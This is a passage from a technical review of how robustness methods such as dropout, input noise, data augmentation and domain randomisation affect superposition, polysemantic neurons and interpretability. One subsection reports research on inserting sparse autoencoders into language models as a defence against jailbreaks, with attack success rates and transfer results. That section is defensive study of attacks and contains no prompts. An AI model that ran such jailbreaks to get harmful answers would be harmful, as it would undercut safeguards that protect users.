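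The results for the deep layers are harder to reconcile. Bereska and colleagues found up to four times as many effective features there, in a network with the same basic design. The difference could come from the task, since ten classes may leave plenty of room in ResNet-18's wide last layers that a thousand classes would fill. The quarter-width experiment supports this, because the extra features disappeared when the deep layers were narrower.

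But the two measures can also give opposite answers about the same layer. Compare two layers of 100 neurons, in which all features are equally strong and equally common:

- *Layer A* has 50 features with perpendicular directions, and 20 of them are active on each input. *F* is 50 and ψ is 0.5, so there is no superposition. An SAE with eight active entries that match the features has to leave out 12 of the 20, so its error is high.
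- *Layer B* has 200 features, with five active on each input. *F* is 200 and ψ is 2, so the features must overlap. But eight entries are more than enough for five features, so an SAE with a large enough dictionary can rebuild the activations almost perfectly.

The layer with superposition has the lower error. The error at a fixed sparsity depends heavily on how many features are active at once, while *F* depends on how many are active across the whole dataset. If adversarial training gave a layer more features but made each of them active less often, Gorton and Lewis would find a lower error and Bereska and colleagues would find a higher *F*. Both measurements would be correct, but only *F* would support a conclusion about the number of features. Applying both measures to the same networks, at several depths, would show whether this happens.

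For now, Bereska and colleagues provide the more informative evidence, because they varied the task and the capacity and the effect changed in a fairly orderly way. Their results rule out a universal reduction in effective features, though not necessarily a reduction in interference. Gorton and Lewis's result is consistent with reduced superposition in one kind of network, but lower dimension or fewer simultaneously active features could also produce it.

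Repeating these measurements on language models would bring another complication, because a neuron that responds to both a financial bank and a river bank may simply be detecting the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared the activity of neurons on pairs of sentences in nine language models. Activity overlapped more when two sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they shared a meaning expressed in different words. In two smaller models, between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on ambiguous words also failed to separate their meanings, and in one of these models a dictionary four times as large hardly helped. One feature responded to 232 ambiguous words and was active on almost half of all inputs. Treating such a feature as a mixture of hundreds of concepts would overstate superposition.

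### Sparse features as a defence

If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, separating them should make it more robust. Gorton and Lewis could not test this prediction in a real network because they had no way to control its superposition. Several other experiments come closer to testing it by making the representation sparser.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into language models without changing the models' weights. At one layer, the SAE encodes the model's activations into a sparse code and rebuilds them, and the later layers receive the reconstruction. The researchers then measured the success rate of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

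On Gemma-2 9B, they varied how many SAE entries could be active. They tested attacks developed on the original model against the version with the SAE, and attacks developed on that version against the original.

| Average active entries | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original → with SAE | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| With SAE → original | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

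Attacks tuned to the original model worked less well on the protected version as the code became sparser. Saiyed and colleagues think the sparse code acts as a bottleneck that leaves an attack fewer directions to exploit. But attacks tuned to the protected version also tended to transfer less to the original model when the code was sparser (bottom row), even though the original has no SAE to protect it. This suggests a simpler explanation. A sparser code rebuilds the activations less accurately, so the two versions differ more, and an attack tuned to one is less likely to work on the other.

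A better test is whether attacks designed for the protected version also fail. Across six models, Saiyed and colleagues report that the median success rate of one kind of attack fell from 55% to 19%. They describe these as attacks designed against each version in the text, but as transferred attacks in the chart's caption. The result would count against the simpler explanation only if the first description is correct. It would also help to compare ordinary SAEs with the partly random ones that Korznikov and colleagues built, which reconstruct activations almost as well (79% of the variance, compared with 85%). If the partly random SAEs protected a model equally well, the benefit could not come from finding its true features.

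The defence has drawbacks, which depend on the SAE's layer. In Gemma-2 9B, 77.3% of attacks succeeded without an SAE. With one at layer 5, only 0.9% of transferred attacks succeeded, but the model also gave harmful answers to 12.2% of harmful requests that came with no attack. With an SAE at layer 35, 51.4% of transferred attacks succeeded. Layer 20 was a compromise, where 13.9% succeeded and ordinary behaviour changed little. On existing collections of jailbreak prompts, the benefit depended on which automated judge was used. The average success rate fell from 23% to 16% according to one judge and from 45% to 41%, which was within the margin of error, according to another. It did not change meaningfully according to a third.

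*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) describes a simpler experiment that makes it easier to see how sparsity could help. It compares two ways of compressing images before classifying them: ordinary principal component analysis, in which every component depends on all the pixels, and a sparse version in which each depends on only a few. With a linear classifier on top, changing each pixel by up to ε can reduce the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights that connect the pixels to the answer. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse components make this sum smaller. For example, a component with 100 weights of 0.1 and one with four weights of 0.5 both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their absolute weights add up to 10 and 2 respectively, so at the same margin the sparse one withstands changes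 five times as large.

This advantage doesn't necessarily extend to attacks with a limited Euclidean length, because both components have the same length. Steunou and colleagues still found that accuracy fell more slowly with sparse components under both kinds of attack. They used a small neural network as the classifier and tested it on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their result concerns sparse weights, whereas an SAE makes activations sparse, and each of its features may depend on every pixel of an image.

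Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested monosemantic features more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, then trained a linear classifier on its features. They made the features more monosemantic either by adding an SAE or by keeping the network's features non-negative during training, which makes them sparser. With correct labels, the three versions were about equally accurate, at 66–67%. When the researchers replaced 90% of the labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell to 34.4% with the ordinary features, 45.9% with the SAE and 48.1% with the non-negative features. The monosemantic versions also did better on images with added random noise, and their lead grew with the amount of noise.

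That is good evidence that a classifier can cope with bad data without its features becoming harder to read, but much weaker evidence about adversarial attacks. Wrong labels disturb the classifier's training rather than its inputs, and the digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise still had almost no protection against attacks.

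## Noise, dropout and polysemantic neurons

Training a network to cope with noise may make its neurons less monosemantic, even though monosemantic features can help a classifier cope with noise. The strongest argument for this effect of training concerns dropout, the random removal of neurons during training. The argument comes from coding theory, the study of how to send messages reliably through channels that damage them.

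### How a code survives dropout

Marshall and Kirchner treat a network as a chain of damaged channels. Each layer can carry at most an amount of information *C*, and dropout erases a share *D* of its neurons. They compare how much information gets through *N* such layers with and without redundancy:

$$C_{\text{without}}\approx C(1-D)^N,\qquad C_{\text{with}}\approx C(1-D)$$

Without redundancy, each neuron carries information that no other neuron has, so dropping a fraction *D* of the neurons in each layer loses the same fraction of the information that reaches it. A network with a redundant code starts with a smaller message, about 1 − *D* of what a layer could hold, and encodes it so that the surviving neurons can recover all of it. The next layer can then encode the full message again, so the losses don't accumulate. With 20% dropout at each of ten layers, the network keeps 11% of its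 capacity without redundancy and 80% with it.

Marshall and Kirchner prove that a layer with dropout can't carry more than *C*(1 − *D*), and that very precise neurons can come close to this limit. Their proof uses neurons that never output zero unless they are dropped, so a zero always identifies a dropped neuron to the next layer. Ordinary ReLU neurons also output zero when they are inactive, so the next layer can't distinguish dropped neurons from inactive ones, and real networks probably fall short of the limit.

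They also trained a very deep network to preserve information about its input despite dropout, and estimated how much remained in each layer. The amount did not shrink exponentially with depth. They chose a task in which a network without error correction would lose all of this information, so the result shows that training can find a redundant code when the task requires one, but not that it usually does.

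### Copies and mixtures

A network could make its code redundant without making its neurons polysemantic, by copying them. Suppose a layer has four neurons for two features, stripes and wheels, and each neuron has a 20% chance of dropping out.

| | Copies | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | stripes | stripes |
| Neuron B | stripes | wheels |
| Neuron C | wheels | stripes + wheels |
| Neuron D | wheels | stripes − wheels |
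| Chance of losing at least one feature | 7.8% | 2.7% |

With copies, the layer loses stripes if A and B both drop out, and wheels if C and D do. With the mixture, any two surviving neurons are enough to recover both features. If A and B drop out, for example, the sum and difference of C and D still give both. The layer loses a feature only if at least three neurons drop out. Mixing therefore makes the same four neurons almost three times as reliable, but it also makes C and D polysemantic.

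Neither layer has superposition. Each layer represents two features in four dimensions, and the features' directions are perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions, and rotating a layer doesn't change that overlap.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on an online forum, describes polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation for it. Another explanation is that the computation itself needs mixed neurons. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

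$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

A network that represents only two quantities, *x* and *y*, can still have polysemantic neurons if the representation is rotated so that each neuron responds to a sum or difference of the two. Someone who looks for a neuron for *x* won't find one, but an investigator who knows the rotation can undo it. When a network has more features than neurons, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

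Marshall and Kirchner expect redundancy to discourage monosemantic codes, which they define as codes with exactly one neuron per input. Copying a neuron violates this definition even though each copy has a single meaning, so their argument doesn't show that dropout makes neurons polysemantic in the usual sense. Dropout does that only if the network mixes features within neurons, which is most useful when it has few neurons to spare. The advantage of mixing in the example also assumes that the next layer can adapt to whichever neurons remain active. A fixed weighted sum can't do that, so a real network may gain less from mixing.

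### Activation spectra under dropout

Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in a trained network by measuring how much a layer's activations varied along each of their principal components. They used an autoencoder built from a ResNet-18 and trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout. Higher dropout generally made the variance fall faster from one component to the next. In the middle and late layers, especially with high dropout, the variance also began to fall in a step, with some components holding a lot of it and the rest very little.

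An ideal linear error-correcting code would produce a sharp step because it uses some directions and leaves the others empty. The measured steps were more gradual, and Marshall and Kirchner suspect that the learned code isn't entirely linear, though they did not identify it.

These spectra are reasonable evidence that dropout increases redundancy, but they can't show whether neurons are polysemantic. Rotating a layer can change what every neuron responds to without changing the layer's spectrum. Groups of identical neurons also produce a step in the spectrum, because each group adds only one component with any variance, even though every neuron could have a single clear meaning.

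A layer might become easier to interpret as a whole even if its individual neurons become harder to interpret. Marshall and Kirchner tested a similar idea by projecting each layer's activity onto a few random directions, which gives weighted sums of many neurons' activity. These sums explained more of the variation in the input images when dropout was higher. A person might still be unable to put that information into words, and Marshall and Kirchner say it is unclear whether redundancy makes a layer easier to interpret.

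They argue on theoretical grounds that the most efficient codes are probably the hardest to interpret. For one task they describe, recovering the input from such a code would be as hard as solving a problem that some encryption relies on. Redundancy makes a code less efficient, so it might also make the code easier to decode, which is another reason for hope.

Some evidence from language models suggests that directions can be readable where neurons are not. Marshall and Kirchner had GPT-4 write explanations of random projections of the activity in GPT-2 XL, and compared them with existing explanations of single neurons. An explanation scored well if another model could use it to predict the activity. Random projections did well in the layers where single neurons did poorly. But they compared layers within one model, not models with different amounts of dropout. Single neurons are also a weak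 baseline. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations accounted for more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 (fewer than 2%).

### Fewer features under dropout

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition, although it might be expected to increase it if dropout makes neurons polysemantic. They trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 bits in three groups of four. Three more inputs indicated which group mattered, and the network had to determine whether that group contained an odd number of ones. They varied the hidden layer from 16 to 128 neurons and the dropout rate from zero to 90%.

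Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of effective features from how evenly an SAE's activity is divided among its entries. This number fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%. Narrow networks lost features sharply, while wide ones were less sensitive. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies of important features use up capacity, so the network drops less important ones. This fits *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which describes features as competing for limited capacity.

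Spreading a feature over many neurons doesn't use up capacity by itself, because a hundred features can each be spread over the same hundred neurons and still have perpendicular directions. The problem arises when neurons drop out. Suppose two features are spread evenly over *k* neurons, so that the products of their weights are positive for half of the neurons and negative for the other half. With every neuron present, the products cancel and there is no interference. Dropout removes a random selection of them, which leaves an overlap with a standard deviation of

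$$\sqrt{\frac{D(1-D)}{k}}$$

With 20% dropout, this is 0.10 for 16 neurons but 0.04 for 128. A narrow network therefore has more interference between the features it keeps, which favors keeping fewer. This would explain why width made such a difference in the experiment.

However, accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had partly failed to learn the task. In that case, the lower count isn't evidence of a better-organised representation. Bereska and colleagues also did not measure how many features each neuron responded to. An SAE can represent a feature with one entry no matter how many neurons carry it, so a lower count could occur with copied neurons, mixed ones or both. If dropout does reduce the number of features while spreading each one more widely, it would make a layer easier to study with an SAE but harder to study neuron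 by neuron.

### Sparse neurons from noisy inputs

Random noise in the input can instead lead a network to use fewer neurons at a time. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders to rebuild clean CIFAR-10 images from noisy ones. The main network had a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons. As the noise increased, fewer of these neurons were active on each image, although the training objective did not explicitly reward sparse activity.

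The explanation lies in the threshold at which a ReLU neuron switches on. Let *z* be the neuron's weighted sum without noise, and *s* the standard deviation that the input noise adds to it. If *z* is far above zero, the noise raises and lowers the output equally often, so its average effect is almost nothing. If *z* is far below zero, the neuron stays off and blocks the noise. Near zero, noise in one direction switches the neuron on, while noise in the other direction can't push its output below zero. The average output therefore rises by

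$$\int_{|z|}^{\infty}(x-|z|)\,N(x;0,s)\,dx$$

where *N* is the density of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. If *s* is 1, this error is 0.40 when *z* is at the threshold and only 0.008 when *z* is two units away from it.

A neuron works best when it is clearly off for most images and clearly on for the few where it is useful. Larger weights can't achieve this, because they increase the noise as much as the signal. Responding to one distinctive pattern and ignoring everything else helps more. With enough noise, many neurons in the autoencoders came to detect edges at a particular angle, or small spots that contrast with their surroundings. Both kinds of neuron resemble cells in animals' visual systems, although Bricken and colleagues compared them only by eye.

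Sparse activity also appeared in language models. The researchers trained small, three-block versions of GPT-2, adding noise just before the part of each block that contains most of its neurons. They then removed the noise and continued training. With a noise level of 3, the share of active neurons was 6% instead of 17% in the first block, 2% instead of 18% in the second, and 13% instead of 30% in the third. The models' performance hardly changed.

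The results were less encouraging in AlexNet, where noise in the pixels produced many dead neurons, which never respond to anything. Dead neurons make a network smaller without making the remaining neurons more specific. The network also reached only about 62% accuracy on new images, compared with 82% for one trained without noise, and its accuracy did not recover after the noise was removed. Bricken and colleagues suspect the convolutional layers were responsible.

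They describe noise as a possible way to remove polysemanticity, but a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that is active on 2% of words might respond to apostrophes in half of those cases and to dates in the other half. The edge detectors are easy to interpret, but the language-model results show only that neurons were active less often. Asking people to predict the neurons' responses to new inputs, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image classifiers, would be a much better test.

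All of these results concern random noise. Noise and sparse activity can hide the gradients an attacker follows while leaving the network vulnerable, so Bricken and colleagues don't claim that their networks resist adversarial attacks.

### Why the type of noise matters

Dropout and input noise favor different codes. Suppose a feature has the value 1, and the next layer reads it by adding equal contributions from *k* neurons. With 20% dropout, the sum averages 0.8, and its standard deviation is 0.4 divided by the square root of *k*, which is 0.4 for one neuron and 0.04 for 100. Dropout therefore strongly favors spreading each feature across many neurons, because it removes each neuron independently.

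Duplicate neurons help against dropout but are wasteful against input noise, because every neuron in the layer receives the same noisy image. Two neurons with the same weights make exactly the same error, so averaging them removes none of it. Bricken and colleagues show that the training loss contains a penalty for pairs of neurons whose errors add up in this way. A network can reduce the penalty by giving its neurons different weights and keeping few of them active at once.

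Noise can also enter separately at each hidden neuron. A network could reduce its effect by averaging over copies, but making the activations larger is easier. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only before the second or third layer, the weights in the preceding layers grew until the activations were so large that the noise hardly mattered. The network then had little need for a sparse code. Larger activations don't protect against dropout, which removes a neuron's whole output however large it is.

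The distribution of the noise also matters. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation of the layer, so by itself it can't favour features that line up with single neurons. In the networks of Bricken and colleagues, the activation function creates that preference by acting on each neuron separately. ReLU and two similar functions generally led to sparse activity, because a neuron could block the noise only by being off. Sigmoid and tanh did not, because they also level off at high values, which lets a neuron block the noise by being strongly on. Dropout singles out neurons even in a purely linear layer, since it removes them one at a time.

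Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, compared noise added to the input, just before the activation function and to the hidden activity. They report that types of noise other than dropout improved a deep network by making its activity sparser, less correlated and more spread out. Activity can be both sparse and spread out because a few neurons can be active on each image while different images activate different neurons. An investigator therefore needs to know which features share a neuron as well as how often it is active.

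### Spare neurons and chance collisions

A sparse code is more robust to noise when the layer is wide. If two unrelated inputs each activate 20 random neurons out of 100, they share four on average. In a layer of 2,000 neurons they share 0.2, so noise is much less likely to make one look like the other. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, make a similar argument and conclude that sparse representations can resist noise better if they have enough dimensions. But width doesn't seem to affect whether activity becomes sparse. Bricken and colleagues found that noise made activity sparse with anywhere from 100 to 100,000 neurons.

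*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) also showed that features can share a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A new network has random weights, so for every feature, one neuron happens to respond to it most. In the paper's toy model, training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activity reduces all the weights of a feature by the same amount. The small weights disappear, leaving the feature in a single neuron. If the same neuron happens to start with the strongest response to both dogs and airplanes, it can end up representing both.

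With *n* features and *m* neurons, any two features have a one in *m* chance of starting with the same best neuron, so the expected number of such collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

For 100 features, that is about 50 collisions with 100 neurons, five with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. Roughly half of them should last. If the two features have weights of opposite sign, they form an antipodal pair and can share the neuron without any error. If the signs are the same, the features interfere and at least one of them loses its place in that neuron. The experiments of Lecomte and colleagues followed the predicted trend. A layer needs only as many neurons as features to avoid having more features than dimensions, but it needs roughly the square of that number to avoid chance collisions. (By the definition of Shi and colleagues, two features that share a neuron with opposite signs are still in superposition,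 because their directions overlap, even if the layer has plenty of unused dimensions.)

A reader of the report objected that only one feature was ever active at a time in the training data, so sharing a neuron carried no penalty. The reader predicted far fewer polysemantic neurons if features sometimes appeared together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely do so, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The objection is serious because the number of lasting collisions could depend heavily on how often features appear together.

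*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper on the same effect, reports that polysemanticity can come from noise inside the network as well as from a penalty on activity. This complicates the hopeful result from input noise. Any training method that concentrates each feature in a few neurons could also make an early collision between features permanent, so the same noise might produce neurons that are both sparse and polysemantic.

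Chance collisions may be easier to repair than superposition, since the network has enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues suggest, but did not test, duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train. The copies might then diverge until each represents one of the two features.

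## Augmented data, varied environments and disentanglement

Random noise has no meaning, so a network trained on it only has to limit the noise's effect on its output. Data augmentation and domain randomisation vary factors that a person could name, such as the colour of a table, the brightness of the light or the wording of a sentence. After training, the network may no longer represent such a factor, or it may still represent it in a separate direction. The network can behave equally well in both cases, but an investigator can find the factor only in the second.

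### Ignoring a factor and keeping it separate

Suppose a robot's camera looks at a ball on a table, and only the ball's position *p* and the brightness of the light *b* vary. Three networks each use two neurons to represent the scene.

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | *p* | unused |
| Disentangled | *p* | *b* |
| Mixed | (*p* + *b*)/√2 | (*p* − *b*)/√2 |

Dimming the light changes nothing in the invariant network, one neuron in the disentangled network, and both neurons in the mixed network. The disentangled network is the easiest to study, because an investigator can read the brightness from one neuron and then check how later layers use it. The investigator can read less from the invariant network but gets a stronger guarantee. If no other path carries the brightness past this layer, the robot's behaviour can't depend on it.

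Invariance to one factor also doesn't determine how the network represents the others. If the ball can move both sideways and away from the camera, a network that ignores the light may still mix those two movements in every neuron.

Training the robot to move the same way in bright and dim light could produce any of the three networks. In the disentangled one, the later layers can ignore the second neuron. In the mixed one, they can add the two neurons, which cancels *b*. We therefore can't tell from robust behaviour what happened to the factor inside the network.

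### When augmentation separates content from style

Some training methods apply the pressure to the representation itself. In self-supervised learning with augmentation, a network called an encoder receives two altered versions of the same unlabelled picture and learns to represent them alike. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such an encoder keeps. They call the factors that the alterations never change "content" and those that they may change "style". One version of their result concerns an encoder *g* that minimises

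$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2^2 \;-\; H(g(x))$$

where *x* and *x̃* are the two versions of a picture. The first term is small when both have the same representation. *H* is the entropy of the representation, which is highest when different pictures spread evenly over the available space. Without it, the encoder could minimise the first term by giving every picture the same representation.

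The two terms together leave only one kind of solution. An encoder that used style would represent the two versions differently, so the first term rules it out. An encoder that left out some of the content could not fill the space evenly, so the second term rules that out too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the best encoder's output is

$$\hat c = h(c)$$

where *c* is the list of content factors and *h* is some function that one could reverse. The representation holds all the information about content and none that belongs to style alone.

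This proves invariance but not disentanglement, because *h* can mix the content factors in any reversible way. For example, if the content is the ball's sideways position and its distance, an encoder that stores their sum and difference still satisfies the theorem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim to separate individual factors.

The proof assumes that the alterations never change the content, that every style factor sometimes changes, and that the picture contains enough information to recover all the factors. It also assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, and that training finds the best solution with unlimited data. Unlike most work on disentanglement, it doesn't require the factors to be independent of each other.

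In simulations with five content factors and five style factors, a second model could recover 98–100% of the variation in content from the representation. It recovered only 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. Being able to predict a factor from a layer therefore doesn't prove that the network stores it separately. If white hares usually appear against snow, for example, someone could predict the background from a layer that represents only the hare.

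### What image alterations keep in practice

Real alterations rarely meet these conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a cow and a dragon, under a coloured spotlight. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder on these pictures with different alterations, then tried to read the known factors from its eight outputs. The first results column in the table gives the accuracy at naming the object, for which guessing would score about 0.14. The other columns give the share of each factor's variation that they could recover.

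| Alterations | Object | Object's position | Object's colour | Background colour | Object's rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

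As expected, colour distortion hides colour and cropping hides position. Neither changes what kind of object is in the picture, so by the theorem that information should survive both. But with either alteration alone, it is mostly lost. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. Two crops of the same picture usually share a background colour, so an encoder can match them by colour without learning any shapes. Adding colour distortion prevents this, so the encoder has to learn what the object is.

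Adding a second alteration exposed factors that the first had seemed to hide. Large crops alone left only 2% of the object's rotation readable, and adding colour distortion raised this to 74%. An investigator therefore can't predict what a network has kept by crossing out the factors that each alteration changes.

A control experiment shows that the alterations cause part of the problem. When the researchers changed the factors in the simulator before rendering the picture, the encoder identified the object perfectly every time. Editing a finished picture is less precise. For example, turning a whole image by 90 degrees moves the object as well as turning it, and colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the simulator never would. Domain randomisation should have an advantage because it changes the simulated scene.

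The choice of alterations also determines what counts as content, even if the person choosing them doesn't realise it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn about this in medical imaging. A slight change of colour might not matter in a photograph of a teapot but could be a symptom in a photograph of skin. An investigator studying a network trained to ignore such changes would see no sign that anything was missing.

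Some augmentation methods change the label as well as the picture. A common one pastes a rectangle from one photograph onto another and mixes their labels by area, so a dog photo with a quarter of its area covered by part of a cat photo is labelled 75% dog and 25% cat. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) reports that training on mixed images made networks less interpretable. It judges interpretability by how well a network's explanations agree with people, how faithful those explanations are to the network, and how many recognisable concepts the network contains.

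A plausible reason is that a label of 75% rewards the network for estimating how much of the picture each animal covers, which has little to do with the features that identify a dog. Measuring the harm requires care, because a network trained on pictures with pieces missing will probably lose less confidence when a test hides part of an image, whatever the explanation highlights. Such differences in confidence can distort the comparison, as they do when the Deletion test is applied to robust classifiers.

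### Two robot arms

Domain randomisation is applied to agents that move, whose networks have to choose actions over time. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to control two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. An agent earned a reward when the tip of its arm came within 10 cm of a red ball. Fetch had to reach points on a table, while Jaco had the harder task of reaching points in a cube of space beside it.

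All the agents saw the scene as a 64-by-64-pixel image from one camera, and some also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. Dai and colleagues used two robots, each with and without joint readings and with and without randomisation, and trained five agents for each of the eight set-ups. In the randomised set-ups, the simulator changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every time step.

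Randomisation made the agents much harder to distract. When a red cube appeared beside the ball, Jaco agents with joint readings reached 26% of their targets without randomisation and 97% with it. But when the camera moved by 20 cm, every kind of agent reached fewer than 40% of its targets. In dim light, which training had not included, the same Jaco agents did worse with randomisation (44%) than without it (59%).

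To see what had changed inside, Dai and colleagues compared each layer's activations across the test conditions, such as the standard scene, the scene with a red cube and the scene with a shiny floor. They used a score called entanglement:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\Big[\log\sum_{b\neq n}e^{-\|x_n-x_b\|^2/T}-\log\!\!\sum_{\substack{a\neq n\\ y_a=y_n}}\!\!e^{-\|x_n-x_a\|^2/T}\Big]$$

Each of the *B* points $x_n$ is a representation, $y_n$ is the test condition it came from, and *T* controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. The first sum adds the weights of all a point's neighbours, and the second adds only those from the same condition. If the conditions form separate clusters, the two sums are almost equal and the score is near zero. If two equally common conditions overlap completely, the first sum is about twice the second, and the score is about 0.69, the natural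 logarithm of 2.

The name "entanglement score" is misleading, because a high score means that a layer ignores the differences between test conditions. It does not show whether the layer mixes the factors it does represent. If the two conditions in the example of the ball and the light are bright and dim, the invariant network scores 0.69 because the light does not affect it. If the change in light is large, the disentangled network scores almost zero. So does the mixed network, because mixing its two neurons in that way preserves the distance between every pair of points.

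The table gives the score without randomisation first and with it second.

| Robot | Joint readings | First convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
| Fetch | Yes | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 1.15 |
| Jaco | No | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Jaco | Yes | 0.11 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 1.21 | 0.66 → 1.37 |

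The score also rose in the second convolutional layer of every set-up, and so in all 16 comparisons. Dai and colleagues correctly read this as invariance to irrelevant visual details. But their summary refers to "more robust, entangled representations", and a reader who knows only the usual meaning of "entangled" could mistake this for evidence that domain randomisation scrambles a network's features.

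The size of the increases is less certain than their direction, because Dai and colleagues first reduced each layer's activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together but distorts larger distances. The agents' behaviour could also have contributed to the increases. An agent that reaches for a red cube moves its arm to a different place, so its camera image and joint readings soon differ from those in the standard scene. If the activations came from each agent's own attempts, part of the greater overlap could reflect more consistent movements.

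The largest increases were in Jaco agents with joint readings, which may have had less visual information to begin with. These agents still reached 92% of their targets when the researchers made the arm invisible, so they evidently located it from the joint readings, and their early layers could ignore it. In the best of these agents, several first-layer filters also looked dead when Dai and colleagues tried to visualise what activated them. But the pictures were a poor guide to the filters' importance, since silencing one filter whose picture was almost black cut the agent's success from 81% to 72%.

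### Clearer filters and a longer memory

Other measurements give a mixed picture of how readable the randomised agents were. Their first convolutional layer had more filters that resembled edge detectors than that of the agents trained without randomisation, whose filters there were simple and colourful. Many of the randomised agents' second-layer filters responded to something like the red ball surrounded by blue-green. A statistical test on all 40 agents confirmed that randomisation gave the filters more spatial structure, which should help someone who reads them one by one.

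The saliency maps also became more focused. To make them, Dai and colleagues replaced a small circle of the image with the matching part of an average image and measured how much the agent's output changed. They had first tried blurring the circle, but some agents mistook the blur for the target. On the new maps, Fetch agents trained without randomisation responded to the distracting objects, while those trained with it mostly did not.

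The maps were still an unreliable guide to behaviour. One randomised Fetch agent's map showed a clear response to the red cube and another's did not, yet the cube lowered success by only three percentage points for agents of the first kind, compared with seven for the second. Similarly, the map of one Jaco agent without randomisation highlighted the cube and that of another barely did, although the cube lowered success by more than 70 percentage points for both kinds of agent. These maps came from only the best agent in each set-up, which makes it harder to generalise from them.

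Dai and colleagues also expected randomisation to produce redundant codes, as dropout can. To test this, they silenced the convolutional channels one at a time and checked whether the resulting success rates were less spread out in agents trained with randomisation. The spread was no smaller, although on noisy images these agents started from a higher success rate. The test could show little in Fetch agents, which hardly suffered from losing any single channel, with or without randomisation. Jaco agents did suffer, and those trained with randomisation showed no extra redundancy.

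The agents' use of memory did increase with randomisation. Each network had a recurrent layer, which passes information from one time step to the next. Dai and colleagues fixed this layer's memory at its average value so that it could carry nothing forward. Among Fetch agents without joint readings, this reduced success from 98% to 66% in those trained with randomisation, but only from 100% to 99% in those trained without it. Among Jaco agents with joint readings, success fell from 99% to 75% with randomisation and from just under 100% to 94% without.

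This makes sense when the colours change at every step. A single image may be confusing, but the ball stays red while everything around it changes, so combining several images helps. Combining images also makes the agent harder to explain, because the same image could lead the randomised Fetch agent to different actions depending on what came before. Someone can explain an agent without memory by studying only its current image.

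The agents' memory itself may be hard to interpret. Although the agents needed to remember things, Dai and colleagues could replace the recurrent layer's trained weights with their original random values in nearly all of them and lose little performance. An investigator looking for a carefully organised memory in those weights might find only a random mixing of past inputs that the next layer had learned to use.

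Changing the colours only at the start of each attempt might reduce this reliance on memory. Dai and colleagues trained agents this way, but to investigate a different problem. Their Jaco agents trained with randomisation but without joint readings did almost perfectly on randomised scenes, yet reached only 65% of their targets in the simulator's plain standard scene. Keeping the colours fixed during each attempt did not remove that gap. Running the memory test on the agents trained with fixed colours would show whether the constant changes caused the reliance on memory.

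### Variety that matters to the task

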